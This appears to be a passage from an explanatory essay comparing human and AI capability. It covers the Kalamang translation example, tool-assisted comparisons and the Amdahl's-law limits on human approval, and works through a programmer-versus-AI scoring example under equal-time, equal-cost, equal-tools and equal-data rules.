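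The gap also shrinks when a trained model learns something new. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Both also drew on what they had learned before, though, and the model had learned from far more data.

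This leaves two reasonable ways to compare learning in people and AI models. One is to count all the words each has taken in since birth or the start of training, and by that measure people need far fewer. The other is to count only the material used to learn a new task, and by that measure current models can sometimes match people. The handicap inference doesn't help to choose between them, because it assumes a person could have an AI's knowledge without having to learn it.

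### A person with tools

Most people who do difficult work rely on more than their own minds. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of many claims about superintelligence, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that biology doesn't set the limits of human ability. Modern people have much the same brains as people who lived before writing, yet can do vastly more because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI should be compared with a person who can use tools, including AI.

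Researchers can give a person an AI and test what they can do, instead of asking what they could do with an AI's knowledge. This removes much of the person's handicap without any imaginary speedup. Looking things up helps less than having an AI. In the study that Microsoft reported in October 2026, physicians with reference materials still made far fewer correct diagnoses than its AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people with simple tools at forecasting elections and other political events.

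A person who could always tell which answer was better would never do worse with an AI's help than the AI alone, because the person could hand in the AI's answer. This is Good's theorem again, and it fails for the same reasons. Checking takes time, and an overconfident person may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Letting people hand in the AI's answer also makes it hard to tell what they contributed, since a beginner and an expert who both do so get the same score.

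The main reply is that speed and stored knowledge are permanent features of AI. An AI still has both when people use it to trade shares, write software or attack a computer network. These advantages therefore count in full when we compare practical power, whatever we decide about intelligence.

A person who uses an AI as a tool doesn't always gain its speed. By Amdahl's law, if a person takes a minute to approve a decision that the AI reached in one second, a faster AI can save at most that second. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people already deal with this by letting automatic systems do the fast parts while they keep control of the whole, as in a nuclear power station. That works when people can say in advance what the automatic part should do, but it is harder when the fast part requires the judgement that the person was there to provide.

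An AI should be compared with a person who has tools if the question is whether people will remain useful, and with an unaided person if the question is what the two minds can do by themselves. An employer choosing between a person with an AI and an AI alone needs to know what the person adds and what is lost by waiting for that person.

### One job under four rules

The choice of comparison rule can change who scores higher. Suppose a company wants to make a slow program faster and scores the result from 0 to 100. After two hours, a human programmer is still reading the code and scores 0, while an AI scores 30. Each doubling of the time then adds 20 points to the programmer's score and 5 to the AI's. They are tied at 40 after eight hours, and after 16 hours the programmer leads by 60 to 45.

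The programmer costs $100 an hour and the AI $5, so the same money buys 20 times as many hours from the AI. We can assume that the company runs several copies at once and that only their total hours matter.

Under the equal-tools rule, both sides have the same software and the same time, and the programmer can also use the AI. The AI works for the first hour and reaches a score of 25, which would have taken the programmer about 4.8 hours alone. The programmer then takes over, and we assume they understand the AI's changes immediately.

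To equalize the learning data, the company retrains the AI from scratch on no more words than the programmer has heard and read. Suppose this AI can't write a working program.

| Rule | Two-hour job: programmer v AI | Sixteen-hour job: programmer v AI |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 0 v 30 | 60 v 45 |
| Equal cost | 0 v 52 | 60 v 67 |
| Equal tools | 31 v 30 | 66 v 45 |
| Equal learning data | 0 v 0 | 60 v 0 |

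On the longer job, the AI outperforms the programmer only when the two are compared at equal cost. On the shorter job, it wins easily on both time and cost, but a programmer who can use the AI does about as well as the AI alone. The equal-cost figures exclude the cost of training the AI and of educating the programmer. Including either cost would require deciding how many other jobs to spread it over.

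The equal-cost result also depends on the AI's price. If the AI cost $20 an hour, the $1,600 for a sixteen-hour job would buy 80 hours of its work, which would score about 57, so the programmer would win. If the price fell to $5, the AI would win, although neither would have become better at programming.
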